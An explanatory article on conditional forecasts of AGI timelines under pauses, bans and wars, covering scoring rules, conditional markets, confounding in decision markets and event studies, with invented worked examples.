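# Conditional forecasts of AI progress under pauses, bans and wars

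## What a conditional forecast is and how it is scored

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another event happens. A typical pair of forecasts gives the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 if governments impose a pause on AI development, and the probability if they do not. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) loosely defines AGI as AI that can do almost everything, though forecasting platforms define it in different ways. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable systems.

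Forecasters post such estimates on public websites, traders bet on them, and researchers ask experts for them in interviews. The idea predates the current interest in AI. In April 1996 the economist Robin Hanson proposed, in *Policy Markets*, bets on whether the United States would go to war, with one price if voters re-elected President Clinton and another if they did not. Before the 2020 US election, the research group Ought ran a series of paired questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as what the level of the S&P 500 would be if Donald Trump won and if he lost. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought wrote that Ought ran the series because "every decision we make involves an implicit conditional forecast". Anyone who buys a stock or moves an office, for example, has guessed what will follow if they do.

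The condition is the event that the forecaster supposes will or won't happen, here the pause. Each of these two suppositions is a branch. The outcome is the event whose probability the forecaster gives in each branch, here AGI by 2032, and the two forecasts together are a conditional pair. The forecast for the branch with a pause is written P(AGI | pause), which reads "the probability of AGI given a pause".

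### Why one number hides the answer

Most published AGI forecasts consist of a single date or a single probability. The law of total probability connects such a number to the two branches:

P(AGI) = P(pause) × P(AGI | pause) + P(no pause) × P(AGI | no pause)

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks there is a 25% chance of a pause. She gives AGI by 2032 a 42% chance if there is a pause and a 44% chance if there is not. Her overall forecast for AGI by 2032 has to be 0.25 × 42% + 0.75 × 44% = 10.5% + 33% = 43.5%. This is a weighted average, so it always falls between the two conditional forecasts and is closer to the one whose condition she thinks is more likely.

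The calculation does not run backwards. Many different pairs give the same total, as two more invented forecasters show:

| Forecaster | Chance of a pause | AGI by 2032 if there is a pause | AGI by 2032 if there is no pause | AGI by 2032 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 42% | 44% | 43.5% |
| Ben | 25% | 30% | 48% | 43.5% |
| Chidi | 25% | 0% | 58% | 43.5% |

Chidi thinks a pause rules out AGI by 2032. Ana's forecast hardly moves with it. Someone who saw only their headline numbers would conclude that they agreed. A median date has the same defect, because it comes from one distribution that blends the worlds with a pause and the worlds without. (Ana's two-point gap is not necessarily her estimate of what a pause would do, since she may also think that governments are likelier to impose one when AI is advancing fast.)

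Some forecasters deliberately leave pauses out of their headline numbers rather than averaging over them. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with estimates of when a leading company would have an AI that outperforms its best programmers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The estimates therefore apply only if those assumptions hold, and anyone who wants an overall forecast also needs a forecast for the case where they fail and the probability of that case.

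How much the omission matters follows from the same law. Subtract the no-pause branch from the total and what remains is

P(AGI) − P(AGI | no pause) = P(pause) × [P(AGI | pause) − P(AGI | no pause)]

Ignoring pauses would put Ana's forecast off by only half a point, which is a quarter of two points. It would put Chidi's off by 14.5 points, a quarter of 58. He would publish 58% if he ignored pauses and 43.5% if he averaged over them. A reader who compared his 58% with somebody else's average could mistake different assumptions about governments for a disagreement about technology.

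It can be hard to tell which kind of forecast a number represents. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates the raw output of the group's models from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts of what will happen in the world. Taken literally, an all-things-considered forecast should average over pauses, wars and everything else. But Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 mainly for other reasons. According to the AI Futures Project, the main ones he gave were unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. Readers can't tell from the adjusted date alone how much weight he put on a pause, or what he would forecast if one began.

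### How Metaculus scores a pair

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users, who stake no money, and combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In February 2023 the site introduced a format for conditional pairs, in which it calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In the example from the launch post, Metaculus (2023), the condition was that Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the search market in March 2024, and the outcome was that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community put the probability of Alphabet's fall at 56% if Bing reached the threshold and 44% if it did not. Metaculus (2023) makes the same point as the example of Ana and Chidi, that two people can agree on Bing's prospects and on Alphabet's but hold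 very different views of how the two are related, and that a conditional pair reveals the difference.

Only one branch of a pair can have its condition met, and Metaculus scores only that branch. It annuls the other, cancelling the forecast with no gain or loss to anyone. The site's general guide uses the example "will it rain tomorrow, if it rains today and if it does not?" If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the if-no branch at once. If tomorrow is then dry, the if-yes branch resolves No, and Metaculus treats it like any ordinary yes/no question.

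The score for an ordinary question is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the site doesn't use the probability itself as the score. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed an event had an 80% chance would expect 0.68 points for saying 80% and 0.80 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe, and the logarithmic rule is proper. Metaculus rescales it into what it calls the Baseline score, which for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A forecast of 50% scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, while a forecast of 90% scores +85 or −232. Someone who believes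 the event has an 80% chance therefore expects about 28 points for saying 80% and about 22 for saying 90%.

Annulment leaves this incentive intact. Write c for the chance that the condition comes true, and q for the forecast on the if-yes branch. The forecaster's expected score on that branch is

c × [expected score of q in the worlds where the condition is true]

since in all other worlds the score is nothing. The factor c shrinks the stakes but does not move the best answer, which is still the honest conditional probability. A forecaster who thinks a pause has one chance in a hundred does best to report the same P(AGI | pause) as if it had nine in ten, though the reward for working it out carefully is ninety times smaller.

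Both questions in the launch example have since resolved No. *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5% in March* (Metaculus, 2023) resolved No because Bing fell short, and *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (Schoenegger, 2023) resolved No in January 2025. Because Bing did not reach 5%, the rule for pairs drops the 56% forecast and counts the 44% forecast. A forecaster who had stayed at 44% the whole time would have given No a probability of 56% and scored about +16. (Actual scores depend on every revision, because Metaculus averages over the time a question is open.) The same forecaster's 56% on the other branch would have scored about −18 against the same result, but Metaculus did not score that branch.

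So a forecaster can build a track record on conditional questions, but only from the branches that came true. For its *Conditional Cup* (2023), which ran from October 2023 to December 2024, Metaculus planned about 60 pairs, at a rate of one a week, and had entrants forecast both branches of each. That is about 120 forecasts per person, of which at most half could be scored. The gap between two branches can't be checked directly either, because only one of them happens. We know how Alphabet fared without a strong Bing but not how it would have fared with one, so we can't tell whether the 12-point difference between the two forecasts was right.

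At first, both questions in a pair had to have yes/no answers. In May 2023, *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (christian, 2023) announced pairs whose outcome is a date or an amount, though the condition must still be a yes/no question. The example was the date on which humans reach Mars if SpaceX's Starship rocket got to orbit in 2023, and the date if it did not. For these pairs, the forecaster gives a probability distribution on each branch, and the score depends on its density at the actual value.

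This is the natural format for AGI, since most people who forecast it think in dates. One pair, with only 15 forecasters, was conditional on three AI labs constraining their systems' capabilities before 2026. The community's date for AGI was May 2030 if they did and April 2028 if they did not. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 branch and left the 2028 branch open.

### Refunds in conditional markets

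A conditional market applies annulment to bets made with money. In Hanson's design, the market cancels every bet whose condition fails and refunds the traders' stakes. For example, a share might pay $1 if AGI arrives by 2032, with a full refund if there is no pause. If AGI has a 42% chance in the worlds with a pause, a trader who buys the share at 42 cents breaks even on average. She expects a profit at any lower price and a loss at any higher one. The worlds without a pause don't affect this calculation because she gets her money back in them. Trading should therefore push the price towards P(AGI | pause), which is also the probability that the logarithmic score rewards a forecaster for reporting.

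The refunds also let traders profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose a share in AGI by 2032 costs 42 cents if it is conditional on a pause, 44 cents if it is conditional on no pause, and 50 cents with no condition attached. By the law of total probability, the price of the ordinary share should lie between the two conditional prices. A trader can therefore buy both conditional shares and sell the ordinary one. If the pause comes, she gets her 44 cents back and has in effect bought for 42 cents what she sold for 50, so she makes 8 cents. If it does not come, she gets her 42 cents back and makes 6 cents. She makes this profit whether or not AGI arrives by 2032.

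Hanson also described a version that needs no refunds. The market issues four assets, one for each combination of condition and outcome, and each pays $1 if its combination occurs. Given Ana's probabilities, the asset for "pause and AGI" should trade at 10.5 cents and the one for "pause and no AGI" at 14.5 cents. Together they cost 25 cents, which matches her 25% probability of a pause. Dividing 10.5 by 25 gives 42%, her probability of AGI if there is a pause.

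On Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, cancelling a market is called resolving it N/A. Traders get back the mana they put in, but Manifold takes back any profit they made by selling shares before the cancellation, which can leave an account below zero. The refund has not always been complete. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* criticizes Manifold for keeping its share of the fees after an N/A resolution in a market on Kamala Harris's chances with each possible running mate, which meant that a bet on a running mate everyone knew she would not choose could only lose mana. Manifold now lets only moderators and staff resolve markets N/A, and it tells people who create markets not to count on getting an N/A resolution. This is a serious limit for a conditional market, because the price means what Hanson intended only if traders trust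 the refund.

### Surveys and interviews

Researchers who survey or interview experts usually don't score the answers or attach stakes to them. They ask for both branches and can use the answers the same day. They can therefore ask about conditions that may never occur and outcomes decades away, for which a forecaster on Metaculus would wait a very long time for a score. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, brought professional forecasters and subject experts together for the AI Pathways workshop. The workshop combined probability estimates with four scenarios for the world in 2030.

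An interviewer can also use conditional questions to improve an expert's initial forecast. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the case of an expert who first puts some distant event at 10% without much thought. The interviewer picks a related development and asks how likely it is, then how likely the distant event would be with it and without it. Combined using the law of total probability, the answers give 13%. For instance, the answers could be 20%, 45% and 5%, since 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5% = 13%. A trader could profit from such a mismatch in a market. In an interview, Molly treats it as a sign that the development was probably worth asking about, because thinking about it changed the expert's mind. The new forecast may be no closer to the truth than the first, and with a distant event nobody will find out soon.

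## When the gap between two branches measures an event's effect

Ana forecasts a 42% chance of AGI by 2032 if there is a pause and 44% if there isn't. Worlds with a pause may differ from worlds without one in other ways, so the two-point gap may not be the effect of the pause.

Researchers who study cause and effect write P(AGI | do(pause)) for the interventional probability of AGI, which is its probability if somebody imposed a pause from outside, whatever else was going on. A legislator who wants to know what a pause would achieve needs to compare this with P(AGI | do(no pause)). An investor who learns of a pause needs P(AGI | pause) instead, because the news is also evidence about the state of AI.

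### How a 20-point effect shrinks to 2 points

Suppose Ana thinks that AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. She gives a pause a 40% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. If progress is fast, she gives AGI by 2032 an 80% chance without a pause and a 50% chance with one. If progress is slow, she gives it a 20% chance without a pause and a 10% chance with one. She therefore thinks a pause makes AGI by 2032 less likely in both cases. The table applies these beliefs to 1,000 imagined worlds.

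| Progress | Worlds with a pause | AGI in these | Worlds without a pause | AGI in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 100 | 300 | 240 |
| Slow | 50 | 5 | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 250 | 105 (42%) | 750 | 330 (44%) |

The bottom row contains Ana's pair. Suppose someone imposes a pause in all 1,000 worlds. AGI arrives in half of the 500 fast worlds and a tenth of the 500 slow ones, 300 in all, so P(AGI | do(pause)) is 30%. If nobody imposes a pause anywhere, AGI arrives in 400 fast worlds and 100 slow ones, so P(AGI | do(no pause)) is 50%. Given Ana's beliefs, a pause cuts the chance of AGI by 20 percentage points, but her conditional pair shows a drop of 2.

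The other 18 points disappear because the two branches contain different mixes of worlds. Fast worlds make up 80% of the branch with a pause and 40% of the branch without one. This raises the forecast with a pause from 30% to 42% and lowers the forecast without one from 50% to 44%. Ana's conditional forecasts follow correctly from her beliefs and would earn her the best expected score. A conditional market whose traders shared her beliefs would settle on the same prices.

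### Common causes, reverse causation and timing

In Ana's example the pace of AI progress is a confounder, a factor that influences both the condition and the outcome. A confounder can produce a gap even where the condition has no effect. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagined a US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, is threatening a nuclear attack and a rebel may overthrow him. Clinton wins in three of seven equally likely states of the world and Bush wins in the other four, and the attack comes in one state of each group. The chance of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Yet in every state the attack would come under both presidents or under neither, so the chance would be 2/7 if either one were put in office in all seven states. The gap arises because Kim keeps power in two of Clinton's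 three states but only two of Bush's four.

The confounder may be a trait of the people who make the decision. In 2022, prices in a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight thought the gap was probably due to escalation between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might take other risks, such as sending in tanks. Similarly, a government willing to ban large AI training runs might also restrict chip sales, so the branch with a ban would include the effects of both.

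Causation can also run from the outcome to the condition. Dynomight gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect. If emissions rise, alarming changes in the climate lead voters to demand action and governments to sign the treaty, so worlds with the treaty have higher emissions. Similarly, a system close to AGI could frighten governments into pausing further work, or one country could start a war to stop another from building AGI first. In either case the event is evidence that AGI is near, which raises the forecast on the branch where the event happens and hides some of the delay the event causes.

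Timing produces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose, with new numbers, that a pause would have no effect. AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, and if it does, no government imposes a pause. If it has not arrived, there is a 25% chance that governments impose a pause in 2029, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2032 whether or not they do. The branch without a pause contains 80% of all worlds, including every world where AGI arrives in 2028. AGI arrives by 2032 in 50 of those 80 percentage points, or 62.5% of the branch. In the branch with a pause the figure is 50%, so the pause appears to lower the chance of AGI by 12.5 percentage points even though it has no effect.

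Question writers can fix this by closing the window for the condition before the window for the outcome opens. Forecasters would then estimate the chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2032, with and without a government pause in 2029. The question also needs a rule that annuls both branches if AGI arrives before 2030. With that rule, both forecasts are 50%. Without it, worlds where AGI arrives in 2028 would count as "no" in the no-pause branch, lowering its forecast to 37.5% and making the useless pause seem to speed AGI up. The window for the condition should be short, because in a long one an early pause might prevent AGI from arriving later in the same window, and the annulment rule would discard that part of the effect.

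Using separate time windows for the event and the outcome rules out reverse causation in the strict sense, since AGI in 2031 can't cause a pause in 2029. It doesn't rule out common causes, because rapid progress in 2028 could still lead to both. Dynomight imagines a company whose new billionaire owner, according to rumour, hates the chief executive and wants to wreck the business. Traders might bet on what the share price will be in two years if the chief executive is dismissed this month. Even if the chief executive was terrible, they would expect a low price after a dismissal, because it would suggest that the rumour was true.

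### How closely the condition depends on AI progress

The gap is closer to the event's effect when the event's causes have less to do with AI progress. An event is exogenous if its causes are unrelated to AI progress. The next table changes only the chance of the event under fast and slow progress. Ana's beliefs about AGI stay the same, so the true effect is a drop of 20 points in every row.

| Condition | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | AGI if it occurs | AGI if it does not | Gap |
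|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by governments that react strongly to fast progress | 50% | 10% | 43% | 41% | +2 points |
| Pause as Ana expects it | 40% | 10% | 42% | 44% | −2 points |
| War with a weak link to AI | 22% | 18% | 32% | 49% | −17 points |
| Exogenous event | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Pause by companies whose progress has stalled | 10% | 40% | 18% | 56% | −38 points |

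If governments were slightly more likely to respond to fast progress than Ana thinks, her pair of forecasts would make a pause appear to bring AGI closer. If companies tended to pause when they would lose little by it, the gap between the forecasts would be almost double the real effect.

Governments would impose a pause or a ban on advanced AI in response to AI, so these conditions are about as far from exogenous as possible. An earthquake that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would be almost entirely exogenous. A war over Taiwan falls somewhere in between. It would probably slow AI down, because the United States and China both depend on Taiwanese chips for much of their computing power, but it is less clear how much AI would contribute to causing the war.

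*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could well begin before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and some observers think its army hopes to be ready for a conflict by 2027, the army's centenary. Xi Jinping may want to take the island in his lifetime, and China's leaders may prefer to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. None of these motives involves AI. When the post appeared, traders on Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author, who claims no expertise on China, thought the first figure a bit high.

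The argument depends on how far off AGI is. When many forecasters expected AI progress to take off in about 2027, their forecasts left little time for an unrelated war to start first. By the time of the post, some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 had median forecasts for superintelligence in the 2030s, which left several more years for such a war. According to the post, the argument matters less to anyone confident of AGI before 2030.

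AI could instead be a reason for the war. In the original AI 2027 scenario, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade of Taiwan only because the United States has more computing power. In another scenario the post describes, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The post also accepts that developments in AI could change China's view of whether and when to invade.

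Both sides could be right about different years. A forecaster would learn little about the pace of AI from an invasion that came while AI was still a minor concern of both governments, but she might learn a great deal from one in 2034, with AGI plainly close. A pair of forecasts about an early war is therefore a better guide to the war's effect. Even then, worsening relations between the United States and China could confound the comparison, because they would make a war more likely and might also make each government more likely to spend heavily on AI. The branch with a war would then contain more of this spending than the war itself had caused.

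### The dispute over decision markets

Much of the thinking about these errors comes from an argument about decision markets, in which an organization uses conditional prices to choose between actions. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. A board might compare the expected share price if it dismisses the chief executive with the price if it does not, and choose the option with the higher price. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, apply the method to war. Traders price the chance of war if the United States moves its troops and the chance if it does not, and the government compares the two.

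Anders_H thought the only certain way to make the prices reflect causal effects was for the decision-makers to commit in advance to following them, so that nothing but the market could influence the decision. Dynomight argues that even this doesn't work, using a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side is heads. Traders bet on whether each coin will land heads. The organizer then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

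Coin A is the better choice by one point. But if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, a share in B is worth almost a dollar. If B is always heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the share will pay $1. If B is always tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran the experiment as a real market and revealed which kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid B far above A, although the prices reflected the true chances by the close.

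Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix such a market. Suppose the market cancels every bet if the final price is below some threshold, and two traders disagree only about what the action would do in the worlds where it cancels them. Under any payout rule the traders expect the same return, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about the action's overall effect. Forecasts about a pause have the same problem, because the score on the if-yes branch never depends on what a pause would have done in the worlds where governments decided against it.

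Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of coin B is badly biased. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. In his account, it arises when traders set a price, new information appears, and someone then makes a decision that depends on that information. He proposes that people who know what the decision-makers know should be free to trade, so that the prices contain their information. Decision-makers should also announce when they will decide, and do so straight after the prices form, so that traders don't have to allow for later news.

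Dynomight has a version of the coin experiment in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day, the market closing and the truth about coin B coming out each have a 1-in-30 chance of happening. Half the time the market closes first, and the organizer flips B if it has the higher price, with a 59% chance of heads. The other half of the time the truth comes out first, and the bet stands only if B is always heads. A share in B is therefore worth about 74 cents right up to the close. Hanson accepts that this price is biased too. He would run a separate market just before each possible decision time, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting.

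In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only when a decision rests on information that the prices lack. In his example, a board knows exactly what its company would be worth under each option and traders don't, and the resulting bias reverses which option the prices favor. But he designed the example as a worst case, and he considers the problem rare.

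*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) disputes this. Its main example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in a strong economy, approval becomes evidence of a strong economy. The price conditional on approval then rises, and the market approves the bull. The traders' beliefs about one another create the confounding, even without an outside confounder.

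The field evidence is thin. The same essay points to Ford, whose staff bet in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Features whose bets traded at low and intermediate prices did much worse than those prices implied. The traders may have reasoned that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But the researchers counted bets on untested features as losses, and Ford may have cancelled those bets instead, which could explain some of the pattern.

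No market decides on a pause or a war, so the bronze bull problem does not arise here, but Hanson's remedies are mostly unavailable. Forecasters give their probabilities years ahead, and governments later act on secret intelligence and on AI news that has arrived since, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Insiders do sometimes seem to trade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that someone bet $32,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before American forces seized him in January 2026, though nobody knows whether the bettor had inside information. Even an insider's bet could not improve a forecast made years earlier if it came that late. Hanson's conditions come closest to holding just before a scheduled vote, when legislators have few secrets left.

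### Randomized decisions

If governments tossed a coin to decide on a pause, the pace of AI would not affect the result, and Ana's pair would show the full 20 points. Formal work on decision markets also relies on chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring rule reliably rewards honesty when an organizer always takes the action with the best forecast. Annulment keeps forecasters honest only if their forecasts do not affect which branch comes true. The organizer can restore the incentive by giving every action some chance of being chosen and paying more for forecasts about the less likely ones.

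*Replication Markets* (2020) describes this arrangement for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 10% chance of selection, bets on it pay ten times as much when researchers repeat it, so traders do best by betting as if researchers will repeat every study. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies a drawback, which is that the organizer must sometimes choose an action with a worse forecast. It proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences instead, so that their scores don't depend on the decision.

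A little randomness barely helps if the forecasts also count when the decision was not random. Suppose governments decide by coin toss 5% of the time and otherwise behave as Ana expects. The gap in her pair then grows from 2 points to just over 3, by the formula in *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*. If the forecasts count only when the coin decides, the gap is 20 points. Dynomight proposes such a scheme, in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die and refunds all bets if it lands on 1 to 19. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* would leave only one decision in a thousand to chance, with much larger stakes because bets would so rarely pay out.

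Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise adopt, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. For a pause, this would measure the effect in worlds where governments want one, rather than the average effect over all worlds. Of the worlds where Ana expects governments to want a pause, 80% are fast. Across all the worlds where they want one, the chance of AGI is 42% if the pause goes ahead and 68% if a random veto blocks it. This effect of 26 points is larger than the average of 20 because a pause makes the most difference in fast worlds, where governments are also most likely to want one.

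All these schemes require the cooperation of whoever makes the decision. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* gives the example of wanting to know what would happen if Apple sued them, and points out that they can't make Apple roll dice to decide whether to sue. Forecasters have even less influence over a government considering a pause, and a government shouldn't start a war at random even if forecasters could persuade it to.

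### Narrower conditions and fixed confounders

Sometimes a narrower condition can select cases where chance largely decided the outcome. Hanson has suggested election markets in which the bets stand only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is nearly random. An AI version could use a bill for a pause that passes or fails by a vote or two, since AI progress before the vote should be about the same in both branches. But the answer would apply only to close results. Dynomight mentions a candidate whose supporters would riot after a narrow defeat but not after a clear one. Similarly, a pause that barely passed might be weaker, or easier to repeal, than one with broad support. For a war, the question could specify the trigger and annul both branches if the fighting began with an attack on AI facilities.

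It is also possible to ask about the confounder directly. Ana can forecast AGI for each combination of pause or no pause and fast or slow progress. She then weights the results by the overall chances of fast and slow progress, not by their chances within each branch:

P(AGI | do(pause)) = P(fast) × P(AGI | pause, fast) + P(slow) × P(AGI | pause, slow)

This gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, and the same calculation without a pause gives 50%. An interviewer could get these numbers from an expert in a few minutes. But they are right only if the pace of progress is the only confounder. Ten confounders with two values each would make 1,024 combinations, each needing two forecasts, and people would disagree about which ten to include. For these reasons, Anders_H judged the method impractical for markets. The question must also define the pace of progress by something that happens before the pause,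 such as test results from the previous year. A pause slows progress, so holding later progress fixed would remove part of the effect Ana was trying to measure.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a way to handle confounders without listing them. Forecasters would predict today what the two conditional forecasts will be just before the decision. In his example, an oil discovery would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning an election. The Democrats would produce 3 points more growth with or without the oil, but the ordinary conditional markets show a difference of only 1.4 points. By the day before the election, everyone knows whether oil was found, so traders who predict that day's prices arrive at the full 3 points.

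The method also works on Ana's numbers. Once the pace of progress is clear, the forecasts with and without a pause will be 50% and 80% if it is fast, or 10% and 20% if it is slow. Her predictions today are the averages, 30% and 50%. Both can be scored whether or not a pause follows, unlike the forecasts in an ordinary pair. As Alexander notes, an error remains if the decision depends on something forecasters still don't know on the last day. Another difficulty is that a pause may have no fixed date. A question about "the day before the vote" would again select worlds with fast progress, because legislators are more likely to hold a vote when AI alarms them. To avoid this, forecasters could predict what the pair will be on a fixed calendar date, such as 1 January 2029, for a pause that begins in the following three months.

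### Event studies

Event studies need no conditional forecasts. Economists look at how a price or forecast moves when news suddenly changes the probability of the condition. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) used a contract on the Irish betting exchange Tradesports that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was out of power by a given date. It treated the contract's price as the probability of war and compared it with oil and share prices from September 2002 to February 2003, before the US invasion.

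When the probability of war rose by 10 points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5%. Scaling these changes up, Leigh and colleagues estimated that war would raise the price of oil by about $10 and lower American share prices by 15%. With oil at $35 and a 75% chance of war, this implied a price of $37.50 with a war and $27.50 without one. Their estimates of the oil effect ranged from about $5 to $14, depending on the statistical method. Unrest in Venezuela was also moving the oil price at the time, so they controlled for it using the yield on the Venezuelan state oil company's bonds. They thought that political news moved both the oil price and the Saddam contract, not that trading in the contract moved the oil price, and that the comparison showed how much a given piece of news affected each.

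Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) later reported in *Using Markets to Inform Policy* that these relationships held after the original sample ended. The industries and countries that had suffered most from war news recovered when the war's immediate consequences turned out better than traders had expected. This is good evidence of how markets responded to the prospect of war, but it can't confirm the $10 estimate, because nobody could observe what oil would have cost in 2003 without a war.

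The estimated effect depends heavily on which news is used to measure it. During the 2004 US election campaign, share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances, and some commentators inferred that his re-election would raise the S&P 500 by about 20%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, pointed out that bad economic news, such as a disappointing jobs report three weeks before the vote, lowered both his chances and share prices. A television debate was a better test, since it could affect Bush's chances without telling investors anything new about the economy. Around the third debate, his chances fell by 3 points and share prices rose very slightly, which implied that his re-election would change share prices by between −9.3% and +2.7%. On election night, his chances rose from 30% to over 90% while shares gained about 1.5%, which implies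 an effect of about 2.5%.

Ana's beliefs show the same contrast. Suppose a surprise election result raises the chance of a pause by 10 points, whatever the pace of AI progress, and does not otherwise affect AGI. Her overall forecast for AGI by 2032 falls from 43.5% to 41.5%. Dividing the 2-point fall by the 10-point rise gives the correct effect of a pause, a 20-point reduction. Now suppose a research breakthrough raises her estimate of the chance of fast progress from 50% to 60%. The chance of a pause rises from 25% to 28%, and her AGI forecast rises to 48.4%. An analyst who did the same calculation with this event would wrongly conclude that pauses make AGI more likely.

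Suitable events may be rare, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested that markets could price ones that never happen. In January 2004, prices implied that the Democrats would win 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards and 50% if they nominated John Kerry. But Edwards had only a 15% chance of the nomination, and if he came from behind to win it, he would probably have campaigned unusually well. A scandal that ruined his main rival would have helped him win the nomination without making him a better candidate. An analyst could use the prices of five contracts on the scandal, the nomination and the vote to work out how Edwards would do if he won the nomination by luck. A question about a pause could use a surprise election result in place of the scandal, though the estimate would cover only the pauses that such a result might bring about.

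Forecasts also have to react quickly, before other news arrives. On election day in 2004, the stock market took about 40 minutes to react to leaked exit polls, and Tradesports took over two and a half hours. Forecasts of AGI on a website with no money at stake are likely to be slower, and other AI news can arrive in the days before most users update.

A change in the probability of an event can also mean different things at different times. Amihud and Wohl (2004), in *Political News and Stock Prices*, studied the same kind of Saddam contract. They found that a rise in its price went with lower share prices before the invasion, when it suggested that a costly war was coming, and with higher share prices during the invasion, when it suggested that the war would soon be over. A jump in the chance of a pause could likewise mean that governments are close to a treaty or that an AI system has just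 done something frightening, and only the first would be a reason to expect AGI later.

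## Why unlikely conditions attract few bets

A conditional price is useful only if somebody corrects it when it is wrong. Traders do this for profit, but they usually can't profit from it when the condition is unlikely.

### What a trader earns by correcting a price

Suppose a share costs 40 cents, pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date, and is refunded if there is no pause. A trader has good reason to think the share is worth 50 cents if there is a pause, but she gives the pause only a 5% chance. She gains 10 cents on average if the pause comes and nothing if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cents.

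The market holds her 40 cents until it settles, say for four years. At 4% interest, the money would have earned 40 × (1.04⁴ − 1) = 6.8 cents elsewhere. She would lose about 6 cents by correcting the price, so she leaves it alone. In general,

expected profit = c × (v − p) − g × p

where c is the chance of the condition, v is what the share is worth if the condition comes true, p is its price, and g is the interest that a dollar would earn before the market settles.

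In this example, buying a share pays only if the price is below about 11 cents. Someone who thinks the price is too high can buy the opposite share for $1 minus the price, but that pays only if the price is above 89 cents. Between those prices neither trade pays, so the price can stay wrong for four years. The next table shows this range for a share worth 50 cents, with interest at 4%.

| Chance of the condition | Prices nobody profits from correcting, one year to settlement | The same, four years to settlement |
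|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary market) | 48 to 52 cents | 43 to 57 cents |
| 50% | 46 to 54 cents | 37 to 63 cents |
| 25% | 43 to 57 cents | 30 to 70 cents |
| 5% | 28 to 72 cents | 11 to 89 cents |
| 1% | 10 to 90 cents | 3 to 97 cents |

The width of the range is g / (c + g), whatever the share is worth. A long wait does some harm in an ordinary market and far more when the condition is unlikely.

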